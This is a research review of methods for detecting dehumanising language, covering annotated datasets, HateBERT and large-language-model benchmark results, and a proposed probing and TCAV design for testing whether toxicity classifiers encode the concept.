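In *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) collected 918 passages, about half from film and television subtitles and half from political web forums. A passage counted as dehumanising if it contained negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust, an animal metaphor, or a comparison with an object.

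The two annotators often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Both marked the same passage as dehumanising in only 55 cases. The published percentages correspond to 23 animal metaphors, 16 negative evaluations, 6 denials of agency, and 5 passages each for disgust and objects. A classifier trained on such data has few examples from which to learn anything except animal metaphors and hostility.

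Engelmann and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive language, on 90% of the passages. They compared it with a baseline that uses keywords and the average pleasantness of the words, and with three HateBERT classifiers that other researchers had trained for related tasks.

| Classifier | Share of flagged passages that were dehumanising | Share of dehumanising passages found | F1 |
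|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and pleasantness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| HateBERT, dehumanisation | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| HateBERT, abuse | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| HateBERT, offence | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| HateBERT, hate | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The F1 of 0.59 is uncertain. The unrounded figures fit 71 correct detections among 130 dehumanising passages, but the 10% left over from fine-tuning contains only about 92 passages. Engelmann and colleagues may have repeated the training with a different tenth left out each time, which would be sound. If they tested partly on the training passages, 0.59 is too high. Only 55 passages were marked by both annotators, so more than half of the 130 were probably marked by just one, which limits how well any classifier could score.

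The abuse classifier scored within 0.09 of the specialised one without any training on dehumanisation. This is partly because the definition was broad enough for negative evaluation alone to count as dehumanising. One example sentence given to the annotators begins "I really hate" and names a religious group. In a different dataset, by Vidgen and others, a similar sentence would count as derogation, a separate kind of hate.

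### Detection with larger language models

*Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) used Vidgen's dataset to test whether language models can separate dehumanisation from other hate. It compared 906 dehumanising posts with 906 mixed posts, about half of them not hateful, and then with 906 posts containing other kinds of hate. The table gives each model's best accuracy from five combinations of prompt and scoring rule; guessing would give 50%.

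| Model | Against mixed posts | Against other hate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Vermin measure | 53.5% | 55.1% |

The vermin measure is adapted from one by Mendelsohn and colleagues. The measures for the other three components did no better, so methods that reveal trends across thousands of articles are of little use for single posts.

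Claude's 78.4% accuracy depends on the scoring rule. The prompt let it call each post blatantly dehumanising, subtly dehumanising or neither, and only "blatant" answers counted as dehumanising. When "subtle" answers counted too, accuracy fell to 53.9%. Judging by the published scores, Claude used "subtle" for about 500 of the posts with other types of hate and fewer than 60 of the dehumanising ones. Some of those 500 may be subtly dehumanising, since Vidgen's annotators gave each hateful post only one type.

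Errors also varied with the target. The models tended to mislabel other kinds of hate against gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanisation, and to miss dehumanisation of refugees, immigrants and South Asians.

Mendelsohn and Budak tested how well the subtler metaphors could be detected in 1,600 tweets. They asked a language model to list the metaphorical words in each tweet, and divided the number of words listed by the logarithm of the tweet's length. They added this score to the cosine similarity between the tweet and the average of some example sentences, such as "they flood in". They had first tried using only the name of each concept, but "water" mostly picked out tweets about people literally crossing the sea.

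With GPT-4-Turbo, the combined score detected clear cases more easily. Its AUC was 0.75 when a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of its annotators said so, and 0.86 when the threshold was 90%. Agreement between the annotators was only 0.32, compared with 0.67 between two of the researchers in a pilot. The language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

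### Why detection scores are not enough

A classifier can detect dehumanisation without representing the concept. If most dehumanising posts in a dataset call people rats or leeches, a classifier that has learned a list of animals will score well. The vermin measure's poor result doesn't rule this out, because the measure compares the whole text with vermin words instead of searching for them.

A low score is equally hard to interpret. The HateBERT hate classifier found fewer than a fifth of the dehumanising passages, but it was trained on a different definition. Its layers may still represent "pouring into the country" differently from "coming into the country", even if it gives both the same label.

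In 2022, Nejadgholi and colleagues named dehumanising language as a concept to examine in future work. The detection studies above evaluate texts and outputs, but do not examine whether a classifier's layers encode the concept.

### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal that nobody has yet validated. It suits any toxicity classifier with accessible layers, including one without a dehumanisation label.

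The researcher first writes matched pairs of sentences that differ only in the dehumanising element, with a separate set for each component.

| Component | Dehumanising | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Likening to non-humans | "Immigrants are pouring into the town." | "Immigrants are coming into the town." |
| Denial of agency | "Immigrants can't think for themselves." | "Immigrants can't cook for themselves." |
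| Moral disgust | "Immigrants make me feel sick." | "Immigrants make me feel angry." |
| Psychological distance | "The immigrants want better schools." | "Immigrants want better schools." |

The table has no row for negative evaluation because, on its own, it is hard to distinguish from insult, and it works better as a control. Each set needs many groups and sentence structures so that the CAV does not represent one template. Several people should rate every pair, and the researcher should drop pairs in which the raters see no difference in how human the group appears.

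Contrast sets then test the other explanations:

- **Insult:** "The tenants are crooks" is as hostile as "The tenants are rats", but treats the tenants as human.
- **Animal words:** "The pests in the cellar are rats" uses the word literally.
- **Group names:** "Immigrants live in this street" mentions the group without judging it.
- **Reported speech:** "He was wrong to call the tenants rats" rejects the comparison.

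The verb "pour" shows how to combine such sets. Suppose the toxicity score before the softmax is −0.5 for "Immigrants are pouring into the town" and −2.0 when "coming" replaces "pouring". For "Water is pouring into the town", the same replacement changes the score from −3.0 to −3.1. "Pouring" therefore adds 1.5 to the score for immigrants and 0.1 to the score for water. The difference of 1.4 is the part of the effect that depends on applying the verb to people.

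Next, the researcher trains a linear probe for each component at every layer, once on [CLS] and once on the average of all tokens. Both sentences of a pair must be in the same set, training or test. The test pairs should contain metaphors that are absent from training, such as parasites when the training pairs used water and vermin. At layer 0, a probe on the averaged embeddings can already detect "immigrants" and "pouring" separately and add up their contributions. Only accuracy higher than at layer 0, and higher than with random labels, suggests that later layers make the combined meaning easier to decode.

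For TCAV, the CAV at each layer is the average hidden state of the dehumanising sentences minus that of their matched partners. The subtraction cancels much of what the sentences in each pair share, including the topic and the group names. Below the last layer, the researcher should move the hidden states of all tokens, not just [CLS]. To create random concepts, she swaps the two sentences in each pair with probability one half, then computes a new CAV. Repeating this 500 times shows which scores the same sentences produce when the direction has no consistent meaning. She should also compute a CAV for insult and compare its direction and effect with those of each component.

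The last step is to check the TCAV result with real comments. People rewrite each comment to remove the dehumanising language but keep the opinion, for example by changing "Stop this flood of immigrants" to "Stop this rise in immigration". If TCAV indicates that the concept raises the toxicity score, the rewritten comments should score lower on average than the originals.

### Three possible results

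The probes might recognise unfamiliar metaphors well above both baselines from layer 6 onwards, while the TCAV scores resemble those of random concepts and the rewriting hardly changes the toxicity score. This would mean that the classifier encodes the component, probably because of pretraining, but doesn't noticeably use it for the label. Developers could then try adding labelled examples of veiled dehumanisation, since the layers already contain the information needed for the label.

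Another possibility is that TCAV scores are high and rewriting lowers the toxicity score, but the contrast sets produce the same effects. If "crooks" raises the score as much as "rats", the classifier is responding to hostility. If a sentence about rats in a cellar also raises the score, the classifier is responding to the animal word. If a neutral sentence about immigrants does so, it is responding to the group's name. Such a classifier may catch "They are vermin" for the wrong reason, miss "They are pouring in", and wrongly flag a comment about pest control.

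The best evidence that the classifier uses the concept would be consistent results across all the contrast sets. "Pouring" would raise the score for people but not for water, the effect would hold for different groups and unfamiliar metaphors, and the human edits would confirm it. Results for metaphors alone would still show only that the classifier uses the likening of people to non-humans. To call the concept "dehumanisation", the researcher would also need similar results for denial of agency and moral disgust, and evidence that a CAV from one component predicts the effect of edits to the others.
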